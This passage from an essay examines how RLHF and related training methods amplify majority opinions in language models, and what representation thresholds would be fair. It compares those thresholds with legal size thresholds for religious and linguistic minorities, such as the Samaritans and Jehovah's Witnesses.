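Step 2 pools everyone's comparisons as though one person had made them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical" user.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of people prefer A. The usual formula for step 2, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the difference between their scores at ln(p/(1 − p)). Step 3 multiplies each answer's probability in the starting model by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then after training

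chance of A / chance of B = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). It also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular simpler method that doesn't use a separate reward model. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

If people split 80 to 20, a β of 1 keeps the odds in favour of the majority's answer at 4 to 1, so the minority's answer makes up 20 per cent of outputs. A β of 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, or about a million to 1.

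| β | How often a 20% group's answer appears | How often a 40% group's answer appears | Group share needed to appear in 5% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in a million | 1.7% | 43% |
| 0.01 | practically never | practically never | 49% |

With β at 0.1, a group therefore needs about 43 per cent of the population to appear in just 5 per cent of answers. No country in the European court's comparison had an electoral threshold close to that. An engineer who lowered β from 0.5 to 0.1 to get better answers would raise the threshold from 19 to 43 per cent without examining anyone's opinions. With no penalty, only the majority's opinion appears, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

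Majority voting among annotators makes this worse. If five annotators vote on each comparison, a 20 per cent group wins only 5.8 per cent of the labels. After training on those labels with β at 0.1, the model gives the group's answer in less than one output in a trillion. The share a group needs for its answer to appear in 5 per cent of outputs rises to 46 per cent.

Starting with a model that favours the minority's answer doesn't help the minority much. Even if the model gave that answer nine times as often as the majority's, training on an 80 to 20 split with β at 0.1 would reduce it to about one output in 117,000.

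The formula describes where training would end if it reached its optimum. Developers can stop earlier, which keeps the output closer to the starting model, and a real reward model has to score answers by generalising from comparisons made on other questions. The exact figures are therefore unlikely to hold for any particular chatbot.

Training can turn a slight preference for one synonym over another into near-exclusive use, and it can do the same with a majority opinion. When Slocum and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, with DPO and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the stories often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. The researchers also cite a study which found that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers after its release.

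### What sampling removes

A chatbot picks each word at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and developers often shorten the list to avoid strange choices. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 90 per cent, and discards the rest.

Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer on whether euthanasia should be legal. With an 80 to 20 split and β at 0.5, the model gives "yes" a probability of 94 per cent and "no" 6 per cent. Because "yes" alone passes 90 per cent, the software discards "no" and no user will ever see it. Under this rule, the minority's answer must have more than 10 per cent of the probability to appear. That requires a group of 25 per cent if β is 0.5, and about 45 per cent if β is 0.1.

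Developers can also adjust the temperature, a setting that makes likely words more or less dominant. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Temperatures above 1 bring the odds closer to even. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 10 would exactly undo the effect of a β of 0.1.

In longer answers, a high temperature also makes misspellings and nonsense more likely. Some of Slocum and colleagues' doctor stories turned into fragments of computer code at a temperature of only 1.4, so raising the temperature can't restore minority views by itself.

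### Three or more answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the size of a group matters less than how everyone else ranks its favourite. Halpern and colleagues explain that RLHF then follows a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to another answer picked at random. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores, because the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its real one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

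*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a colour gets a point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although 60 per cent of the group rank blue first.

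An even smaller group can win if there are more answers to choose from. With m answers, any group larger than 1/m of the population can get its favourite chosen if everyone else ranks that answer second and the group ranks the majority's favourite last. With ten answers, 11 per cent is enough. But if everyone else ranks the group's favourite last, even 49 per cent isn't enough. A small sect whose view most people find strange but harmless would therefore do better than an equally small one whose view most people detest.

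The result in the colour example also depends on which answers people compare. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might rank a slightly clumsier paraphrase of red. Adding a paraphrase of the minority's answer can therefore make that answer win. Halpern and colleagues warn that models naturally produce many near-copies of an answer, and that the number of copies reflects how the developer sampled and filtered answers as much as what people want.

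A minority's view can also be included if one of the options is a balanced answer. Suppose 80 people support legal euthanasia and 20 oppose it, and they rank an answer in favour, an answer against and one that presents both sides. A first place earns two points and a second place earns one. If everyone ranks their own side's answer first and the balanced one second, the answer in favour gets 160 points, the balanced answer 100 and the answer against 40. The balanced answer wins only if more than 30 of the 80 supporters rank it above the answer in favour. Whether RLHF produces answers that mention the minority's view can therefore depend on how many people in the majority prefer such answers.

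According to Halpern and colleagues, taking a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the rewards changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in head-to-head majority votes. Blue wins because it beats both other colours. Under this rule, losing by 51 to 49 counts the same as losing by 99 to 1.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want to replace RLHF with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose an answer at random but always picks one that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. It would always choose blue. Nash learning approximates this rule, and Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it preserves average satisfaction better than RLHF does. Neither method helps a minority on a question with two answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that RLHF without a penalty and Nash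 learning always choose the larger side's answer, however narrow its lead.

### Training for smaller groups

Slocum and colleagues propose a fairly simple fix called Soft Preference Learning. The penalty in RLHF both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its outputs varied, and their method gives each of these its own setting. If the starting model treats two answers equally and a share p of people prefer the first, the odds of the trained model giving the first rather than the second are (p/(1 − p))^(1/α), where α is the setting for variety. Setting α to 1 makes the outputs match the group shares.

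In practice, quality fell when α was too high, and the researchers got the best results with a compromise. In their doctor stories, α was twice β. If β were 0.1, this setting would raise the odds to the fifth power, so a 20 per cent group's answer would appear about once in a thousand outputs. That is a thousand times as often as one in a million, but few users would notice.

They also give a reason to amplify the majority somewhat. Annotators disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the data they used, and much of that disagreement was probably due to carelessness or chance. A model that reproduced all of it would copy people's mistakes along with their values. But a single comparison doesn't show whether an annotator held a minority view or clicked the wrong button.

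#### Protecting the worst-off group

An earlier method tries to separate groups by looking at several comparisons from each person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first showed how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. GPT-4 played users from two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

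One method sorts people into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to please whichever group is least satisfied. In three tests with simulated users, the new model's answers were better than the original model's by the smaller group's standards in 56 to 60 per cent of comparisons, compared with 45 to 46 per cent for ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority. The larger group did at least as well as before.

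These tests used only 50 prompts, and the developer had to set the number of groups in advance. The two groups were equally large when the software learned to tell them apart, so the tests don't show that the software could find a group that made up only a tenth of the total.

Once the software has identified a group, that group has as strong a claim as any other, even if it contains only 1 per cent of users. The inclusion threshold is therefore the smallest group that the software can detect. This could protect disabled people who fear pressure to die, but it would equally protect a handful of extremists.

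#### Matching outputs to group shares

Kim and colleagues instead try to give each group's favourite answer a share of outputs in proportion to the group's size. Comparisons between pairs of answers alone don't reveal those sizes. Suppose half of a population ranks red first, green second and blue third, and the other half ranks them in reverse, so green is nobody's favourite. In another population, half rank green first, red second and blue third, and half rank them in reverse, so green is the favourite of 50 per cent. In both populations, every comparison between two colours is a tie.

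The researchers get around this by calculating the largest size each group could have. If only 40 per cent of people prefer red to blue, red can't be the favourite of more than 40 per cent. Each answer's limit is the share of people who prefer it to the rival that does best against it. The researchers then divide the outputs in proportion to these limits. In the five-person example, the limits are 60 per cent for blue, 40 per cent for red and zero for green, which match the true shares.

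Kim and colleagues tested an alternative to RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. With this method, every group's favourite got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share of recommendations, while with RLHF some groups' favourites got none. However, the film the method recommended beat a randomly chosen one in only 60 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for RLHF.

The results were weaker for a small language model trained to answer questions about favourite colours. The worst-served group got only 9 per cent of its proportional share, compared with practically nothing under DPO. The two methods were much closer on more realistic prompts about expertise and writing style.

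Kim and colleagues prove that no system that learns only from comparisons between answers can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of possible answers. With 20 films to choose from, that is 10 per cent of its share. They also prove that a method which guarantees every group some fixed part of its share can't always choose the answer that beats all others head to head. Developers could avoid the first limit by also asking people for their favourite answer. The second would remain, so someone has to decide how much of the majority's satisfaction to give up.

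### What summaries leave out

Governments and companies also use language models to condense thousands of public comments into a page or two, and no training method guarantees that the summary will include a minority's comments.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a large test of such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. On five questions, including those on tariffs and accepting refugees, people chose between two sides. The other five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

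Five leading models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. A further 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions. They used a five-point scale to rate how well a summary represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to assess summaries by 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, all since replaced by newer models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the models read more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

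#### Two kinds of minority

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes had lower representation scores with all 18 models. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers had converted the ratings from a five-point scale, on which 0.08 corresponds to roughly two-thirds of a point.

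People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also used software to find opinions that differed in meaning from others on the same side or topic. They treated the most unusual tenth as minority opinions. The average gap for these was 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI, and 0.036 across all ten original questions. Each model's average across the ten was between 0.031 and 0.040.

As a control, the researchers split the opinions at random into two groups, keeping the same proportions. The gap between the groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group sizes does not explain the results.

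The two methods overlapped on fewer than 10 per cent of the people whom either counted as a minority. Many who described themselves as a minority held fairly common opinions but expressed doubt or isolation. One said that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. The people the software picked out generally didn't think of themselves as a minority. They included someone who used AI to help brew kombucha and someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race.

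Some of the gap may therefore be harmless. A summary for policymakers can reasonably omit kombucha, and undecided people are hard to represent. Neither method singles out groups like the wheelchair user's, whose members share a clear objection that most people don't hold. The study also can't show how large a group must be before summaries include it, because the researchers fixed the software's minority at a tenth.

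#### How far to trust the judge

All these gaps depend on DeliberationJudge's scores, which had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When general-purpose language models rated the same summaries, their correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities, and the best model averaged only about 0.2 overall, so a developer would learn very little by asking an ordinary chatbot whether a summary was fair to minorities.

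A correlation of 0.48 is high enough to detect differences between large groups of opinions, but too low to predict reliably whether one person would feel represented. The judge may also underrate how well a summary covers unusual opinions, because they were rare in the sample of the public it was trained on. Random selection wouldn't reveal this bias, but the researchers could check for it by asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries themselves.

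## Rights-based arguments and small sects

A religious sect of a few thousand people fails almost every test of size. Its members might reply that size is the wrong test, because prison officers let a prisoner pray regardless of how many people share her faith. Perhaps AI developers should also disregard a sect's size when deciding whether outputs should reflect its beliefs.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave this argument its best-known form in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he described individual rights as trumps. Governments usually justify a policy by its benefits to the community as a whole. If a person has a right to do something, such a benefit isn't enough to justify stopping her, even if many people would share in it. Dworkin thought a government could override a right to protect somebody else's right or to prevent a catastrophe, but not for a modest gain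 in general welfare.

He also objected to counting people's wishes about how others should live, as opposed to wishes about their own lives. If 99 people in 100 dislike a sect and want it to keep quiet, counting that wish gives them control over the sect's share of attention as well as their own. Sorensen and colleagues' poll about which views are reasonable has this flaw, and so does RLHF when there are several possible answers.

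Rights protect a person from what a majority might do to her, but leaving her view out of a paragraph about euthanasia doesn't stop her from practising her religion. Freedom of religion alone therefore doesn't show that an AI answer should include her view. Legislators and judges have had to decide which entitlements depend on a group's size, and their decisions are a useful guide.

### Rights that one person can claim

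Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids states from denying members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities their own culture, religion or language. It sets no minimum size for a minority. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 23* (1994), an interpretation by the experts who monitor the treaty, states that members need not be citizens or even residents, so a few visitors can qualify. A government cannot remove this protection by declaring that it has no minorities, because objective criteria determine whether a minority exists. The right still requires a group of some kind, since people exercise it "in community with the other members".

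Freedom of religion protects even a belief that only one person holds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981) concerned a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a foundry that made sheet steel. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Every other department with openings also made weapons, so he quit, and Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. The state's highest court gave weight to the view of another Witness at the plant, who saw nothing unscriptural in the work. It also found Thomas's position inconsistent, because he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank.

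The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It asked only whether Thomas had quit because of "an honest conviction that such work was forbidden by his religion". Beliefs "need not be acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others", and judges should not decide which of the two Witnesses understood their faith better. The ruling protects a dissenter inside a group as fully as the group itself. The Court left room to reject a claim that was bizarre and clearly nonreligious in motivation, and a state could still override a sincere belief if it had a compelling reason and no less restrictive means.

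In a 1989 ruling that the U.S. Department of Labor circulated, the court went further and held that a claimant need not belong to any sect. Membership only makes a sincere belief easier to identify. The number of people who share a belief is evidence that it is sincere, but other evidence can take its place.

In *Campbell and Cosans v. the United Kingdom* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights considered objections by the parents of two children to corporal punishment in Scottish schools. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, records in its summary, *Campbell and Cosens v. The United Kingdom*, that one of the children was suspended. The court accepted that the parents' objection was a philosophical conviction, which the state had to respect in educating their children. To qualify, a view had to be cogent, serious, cohesive, important, worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible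 with human dignity, but it did not have to be shared by any particular number of parents.

An AI developer could not easily copy either court. Testing sincerity requires questioning the person who makes a claim, and nobody is making one when a chatbot answers a general question about euthanasia. Seriousness is a property of the view, so a developer could assess it in advance, but then its staff would have to judge which religions are cogent. Supporters of justified representation favour counting people because it avoids that judgement.

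### Laws that count believers

Other laws do set a minimum size for religions. Austria has two levels of recognition. A group needs at least 300 people to become a registered religious community, according to ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It can then own property, open places of worship and go to court in its own name. To become a religious society, a group needs two members for every thousand people in Austria, which meant about 16,000 in 2008. Religious societies get tax advantages, find it easier to run schools and can send representatives to regional education boards.

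The difference in legal status affects individual believers. ICLRS's *March 2009* (2009), a digest of religious freedom cases, describes a Jehovah's Witness preacher whom the Austrian military refused to exempt from service because his religion held only the lower status.

Jehovah's Witnesses first applied for recognition in Austria in 1978 and waited 20 years for legal personality of any kind. When they applied for a higher legal status in 1998, the minister refused because they had not yet been registered for ten years. In *Religionsgemeinschaft der Zeugen Jehovas and Others v. Austria* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that the 20-year delay violated freedom of religion and that the ten-year wait was discriminatory. The court reasoned that a waiting period might be necessary for a new and unknown group, but the authorities had known the Witnesses for decades. Austria had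 also recognised the Coptic Orthodox Church in 2003, only five years after registering it.

The court did not rule on the membership minimum, because the minister had relied only on the waiting period. The government defended the minimum as a sign that a group could carry out duties such as organising religious teaching in schools. The Witnesses, then the fifth largest religious community in Austria, replied that most of the societies Austria already recognised were too small to meet it. If that was true, a group could carry out those duties without meeting the minimum. The Witnesses gained the higher status on 7 May 2009, as the court later noted in *Jehovas Zeugen in Österreich v. Austria*.

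After these cases, Potz and Schinkele write in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Bundesgesetzes*, a 2010 ruling by Austria's Constitutional Court required a change to the waiting period. The draft law that reached the Austrian Parliament offered a quicker route to groups that belong to an international religion at least a century old, but kept the minimum of two per thousand.

Slovakia's minimum is more than four times as high relative to its population. To register, a church needs affidavits from 50,000 adult members who are citizens and permanent residents, giving their names, addresses and personal identification numbers (Smid, *Slovakia*, 2026). Only 18 bodies have registered. The previous minimum of 20,000 was already the highest among the 55 OSCE states, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission. Slovakia's Constitutional Court upheld the system in February 2010, before legislators raised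 the minimum.

Supporters of the Slovak rule point to state funding. Havelková (2018), in *The Amendment of the Religious Registration Law*, notes that registered churches get money directly from the state budget. But the minimum also controls whether a group may officially identify itself as religious, which costs the state nothing. The U.S. State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom* says that a smaller group may register as a civic association, provided it doesn't identify itself that way.

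A 2024 bill would have lowered the minimum to 150 people and separated registration from special rights in education and chaplaincy. It failed, as did a 2023 proposal to create a new category of "religious association" with the same minimum. Separating registration from special rights was sensible, because reasons for limiting subsidies don't justify limiting which groups may call themselves religions.

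Counting can also put the people being counted at risk. Members of a sect with reason to fear the authorities may not want to hand over their identity numbers, so a headcount is least reliable for some of the groups that most need protection. A developer's survey of religious opinion would have the same problem.

### Laws that count speakers

Language laws set population thresholds more explicitly. Under Finland's Language Act, a municipality is bilingual if speakers of its minority language, whether Finnish or Swedish, make up at least 8 per cent of its population or number at least 3,000. Residents can then deal with the municipality in either language. Swedish speakers are only about 6 per cent of Helsinki's population, but the city qualifies because they number more than 3,000.

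A bilingual municipality loses that status only when the minority falls below both 3,000 people and 6 per cent. The gap between 6 per cent and the 8 per cent threshold for gaining the status prevents a town from changing its signs and forms whenever a few families move. AI developers could use a similar gap. A view that entered a model's standard answer at 5 per cent might stay until it fell to 4, so that random variation between polls didn't keep adding and removing it.

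In Slovakia, members of a national minority may use their language with local authorities where they make up at least 15 per cent of a municipality's population. In 2011 parliament lowered the threshold from 20 per cent but required a group to reach it in two successive censuses, so no new municipality could qualify before the 2021 census.

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some counties and other jurisdictions to provide ballots and election information in a second language. It applies where more than 5 per cent of voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to one language minority and don't know English well enough to take part in elections. The group's illiteracy rate must also be above the national rate. The law covers only Spanish and the languages of Asian Americans, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so speakers of Haitian Creole don't qualify however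 many there are.

| Entitlement | Smallest group that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Practising a minority religion under Article 27 | No minimum |
| US unemployment benefit after leaving a job because of a religious belief | 1 person |
| Free interpreter in a criminal trial | 1 person |
| Registered religious community in Austria | 300 people |
| Religious society in Austria | 0.2% of the population |
| Registered church in Slovakia | 50,000 adult members |
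| Services in both languages in a Finnish municipality | 8% of residents or 3,000 people |
| Minority language in Slovak local offices | 15% of residents |
| Election materials in a second language in the US | More than 5% or more than 10,000 voting-age citizens |

### Why some entitlements depend on size

At first sight, a sect needs a minimum size to claim services that cost money, but not to claim freedom from interference. Leaving a sect alone costs a state little, but a state that had to run schools for every sect would soon run out of money.

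Several entries in the table don't fit this pattern, though. The treaty that contains Article 27 also gives anyone accused of a crime a free interpreter if they can't follow the trial. This costs money, especially when nobody else in the country speaks the defendant's language. The Supreme Court awarded Thomas a payment from public funds despite Indiana's worries about its insurance fund. The UN Human Rights Committee also holds that states must protect minorities from private persons and may need to take positive measures to help them keep their culture. Slovakia's rule is an exception in the opposite direction, because it requires a group to have many members merely to be called a religion.

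The individual's potential loss explains these cases better than cost alone. A defendant without an interpreter may go to prison without understanding why, and Thomas had to choose between his faith and his income. A Swedish speaker in a Finnish-speaking town who also reads Finnish loses much less from a Finnish-only form. The group's size matters most for a standing service that each user could manage without.

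Whether a threshold should be a number of people or a percentage also depends on the kind of burden involved. Translating a ballot costs about the same for 10,000 voters in a huge city as in a small county, so it makes sense for the American and Finnish laws to accept an absolute number. But an extra sentence in an AI answer takes up every reader's time, so the total burden grows with the audience, and the share of readers who benefit is the better measure.

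### What a sect can ask of a chatbot

A sect might ask an AI developer for any of these things:

- an accurate description whenever an answer mentions the sect
- help on the sect's own terms when a member asks for it
- a mention in answers to general questions

Accurate description should not depend on a group's size. A true sentence about a small religion is usually no longer than a false one, so accuracy takes nothing from other readers. Accuracy also requires avoiding generalizations that implicitly leave a sect out. "All Christians accept blood transfusions" is false if even one Christian doesn't, so even a lone dissenter has a good claim to have "all" changed to "most".

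A rights-based argument supports a small sect's claim to be described accurately, but not a claim to approval or to the description its leaders would choose. An accurate account may include what former members say about the sect.

**Help on the sect's own terms**, a case of steerable pluralism, hardly depends on size either, because only the person who asked has to read the answer. The model needn't test anyone's sincerity, since a student writing an essay can use the same explanation as a believer. For a language with few speakers, though, developers may need new data and testing. A developer choosing which languages to support is in much the same position as a Finnish municipality and can reasonably set a minimum number of speakers.

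Mentioning a small sect in a general answer leaves less space for other views. A 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read, or about 100,000 hours in total if a hundred million people read it. Someone who follows Dworkin could object that rights are meant to prevent adding up trivial losses in this way, because nobody loses more than four seconds. That objection would be strong if omission seriously harmed the sect. Usually it doesn't, so the losses on both sides are small, and counting people is a fair way to decide.

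The 2008 Austrian judgment suggests one limit on that freedom. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state offering religious groups a special status must give them all a fair opportunity to apply and must apply its criteria without discrimination. Likewise, a developer that includes one tiny church in a general answer should have a reason for omitting another of the same size with as much at stake.

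### The Samaritans and the holy mountain

The Samaritans are an ancient Israelite people with fewer than a thousand members. Most live on Mount Gerizim, near Nablus in the West Bank, or in Holon, near Tel Aviv. They have their own version of the Torah and believe that God chose Gerizim, rather than Jerusalem, as the place of worship. If they number about 900, they are roughly one in nine million of the world's population, and a pollster would need to question about 27 million randomly chosen people to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching one. Slovakia's minimum membership for a church is more than 50 times the total number of Samaritans.

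If a user asks which mountain is holy, a chatbot can reasonably answer that it depends on the religion and give a few examples, such as Mount Sinai, the Temple Mount and Mount Kailash, which is sacred to Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and followers of Bon. It has no special reason to include Gerizim, the Samaritans' holy mountain, because hundreds of mountains are sacred to somebody, and most of the peoples who revere them outnumber the Samaritans.

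If the user asks instead which mountain God chose in the Torah, the answer should include Gerizim. Jews and Samaritans have disagreed about this for more than two thousand years, and their texts differ. In Deuteronomy 27:4, where Moses tells the Israelites to set up stones on a mountain, the standard Hebrew text names Mount Ebal and the Samaritan text names Gerizim. An answer that gave only Jerusalem would hide the dispute the question is about. The Samaritan view should be included because Samaritans are one of the two main parties to that dispute, even though there are about 17,000 times as many Jews.

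The Samaritans would also qualify if developers counted published sources. In the Gospel of John, a Samaritan woman raises the question of the two mountains with Jesus, and scholars have written about it ever since. That coverage is partly due to luck. An equally small people whose holy mountain never appeared in a famous book would have far fewer sources, so a developer who relied on source counts would favor groups that happen to appear in famous ancient texts.

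A Samaritan teenager who asks how to prepare for Passover needs an answer based on Samaritan practice. Samaritans sacrifice sheep on Mount Gerizim at Passover and follow their own calendar, so instructions for a Jewish seder wouldn't help her. The size of her community shouldn't affect how well the model answers. If the model lacks the details, its answer should acknowledge that rather than substitute the customs of a larger religion.

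### Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusion

Jehovah's Witnesses are about ten thousand times as numerous. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts their membership at 9.2 million worldwide and 1.3 million in the United States. That is still only about 0.1 per cent of the world's population and 0.4 per cent of the US population. They are almost alone in objecting to transfusion on religious grounds, citing the Bible's instruction to believers to "abstain" from blood.

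A user who asks when doctors give blood transfusions wants to know about blood loss, anaemia, matching and risks. The answer needn't mention the Jehovah's Witnesses' view, which has no bearing on these. If it discusses consent, it could add that some patients refuse blood for religious reasons, which covers the Witnesses and others. If the user asks why people refuse transfusions, the answer should certainly discuss the Witnesses, since they account for so many of the religious refusals.

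Jehovah's Witnesses changed their position on blood in 2026. AABB, an association for transfusion medicine, reported in *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026) that on 20 March their governing body let members decide for themselves whether to have their own blood stored for later use. A larger change came on 18 September. Accepting another person's red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets is now a matter of personal conscience, according to Jehovah’s Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, but they still refuse whole blood. Since hospitals mostly transfuse components rather than whole blood, the old summary, "Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions", is now seriously misleading.

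A language model is still likely to repeat the old rule. Decades of text describe that rule and only a few months of text describe the new one, so going by the amount of text would favour the wrong answer for years. AJWRB's *Jehovah’s Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns for reform of the policy, found that even some of the Witnesses' own web pages for clinicians still described the old rule on 20 September.

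A relative of an unconscious patient might ask a chatbot what Witnesses accept and pass the answer on to a doctor, so an error could affect treatment. AJWRB points out that a patient's religion no longer predicts which blood components he will accept, and that many patients signed advance refusals under the old rule. The chatbot should therefore describe the current teaching and say that the patient's own wishes decide the matter.

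A Witness who asks for help before an operation should get an answer that takes her faith as given. It would set out the choices her religion now leaves to her and the medical risks of each, without pressing her to accept or refuse. She may hold a stricter view than her church requires and still refuse red cells. The Supreme Court protected Thomas even though he was stricter than his friend at the foundry. The answer can respect her belief without softening the medical facts. Critics, including former members, say the teaching has caused preventable deaths, and an answer about its history should report that.

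### Whether these rights bind companies

A legal objection to these arguments is that Article 27 and the First Amendment restrict governments, and AI developers are mostly private companies. A Samaritan who finds no mention of Gerizim in an answer could not sue under either. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect minorities against violations by private persons, but a chatbot that leaves out a religion doesn't prevent anyone from worshipping. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding. In the United States, a law that forced developers to mention particular religions might violate the developers' freedom of speech.

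The objection fails when a government uses the model. Suppose Indiana's unemployment office had a chatbot assess claims, and it rejected a claim from a Jehovah's Witness who had left a weapons factory, on the grounds that most Witnesses in its training data saw nothing wrong with such work. The state would repeat the mistake that the Supreme Court corrected in 1981. Agencies that buy language models should therefore check that the models don't infer a person's beliefs from what most members of that person's religion believe.

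For private uses, the argument has to be moral rather than legal. A company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people can spread a false belief about a small religion more widely than most governments could, and the religion's members have little power to correct it. This is a good reason for the company to be accurate, whether or not a court would require it, but a much weaker reason to mention every sect, since private publishers have never had a duty to include anyone.

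### Whether a right to be mentioned has any limit

If a sect of 900 has a right to appear in general answers, it is hard to see why a sect of nine, or one person with a private revelation, does not. People can also keep founding new religions, so a chatbot could not list them all. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), when it refused to exempt members of the Native American Church from a drug law that banned peyote, which they used in worship. The majority admitted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put small religions at a disadvantage, but preferred this to a system in which each person's conscience determined which laws they had to obey.

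This is a convincing objection to a general right of mention, but not to the other two claims. Accuracy matters only when an answer refers to a group, and help on a group's own terms matters only when somebody asks, so both stay manageable however many religions there are.

For general answers, a relevance test gives small groups most of the protection that a right of mention would. A small group should appear if the question is about a dispute to which it is a main party, as the Samaritans are in the dispute over the Torah's chosen mountain, or if the answer would be false without it. Developers still have to judge what a question is about, and they will sometimes get this wrong. But the number of required mentions doesn't multiply with the number of sects, because very few sects are main parties to any given dispute.

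The sect that forbids any medical step that might shorten life is not a main party to the debate about legalising euthanasia. Its members would probably agree that nobody may end a human life, so an answer that includes the religious believer's view already covers part of theirs. A seven-word clause, such as "some religious groups also reject withdrawing treatment", could cover their stricter rule along with similar rules held by a dozen other small sects.

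## Harm-based arguments and extremist positions

Mentioning the sect that rejects withdrawing treatment takes readers a few seconds and endangers nobody, because the sect's rule binds only its own members. The extremists in the euthanasia debate, by contrast, want the state to kill severely disabled people without their consent. Mentioning their view might help it spread, which would harm disabled people. But leaving a view out can also do harm, even to people who reject it. A developer has to weigh both harms, and the group's size affects them less than one might expect.

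### Mill's case for hearing one dissenter

The best-known argument that silencing a view harms everyone comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that if "all mankind minus one" agreed, they would have no more right to silence the one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence them. He argued that silencing an opinion robs everyone who might have heard it, including later generations, as well as the dissenter. If an opinion were valuable only to its holder, it would matter whether the censor had wronged a few people or many. Because the harm instead depends on the size of the audience, the argument is as strong for one dissenter as for a million.

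Mill gave four reasons why the audience loses:

1. The dissenter may be right, and people who suppress the opinion are assuming that they can't be wrong.
2. A mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, which the prevailing opinion may lack.
3. Even if the prevailing opinion is wholly true, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.
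4. In time they may lose its meaning too, and repeat it as a formula that has no effect on how they live.

One objection to the first reason is that people must often act on uncertain beliefs, so they can exclude a view without claiming to be infallible. Mill replied that we can be confident in a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed. His example was Newton's physics, which Einstein later corrected.

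The four reasons support different kinds of inclusion. The first two require only that somebody can find the view and test it, so a model can satisfy them by explaining the view on request. The last two require ordinary readers to come across a serious objection without asking for one, since people who feel sure of an opinion seldom look for criticism of it. They don't require any real dissenters, so on this reasoning the inclusion threshold is zero. Where an important truth has no opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments available.

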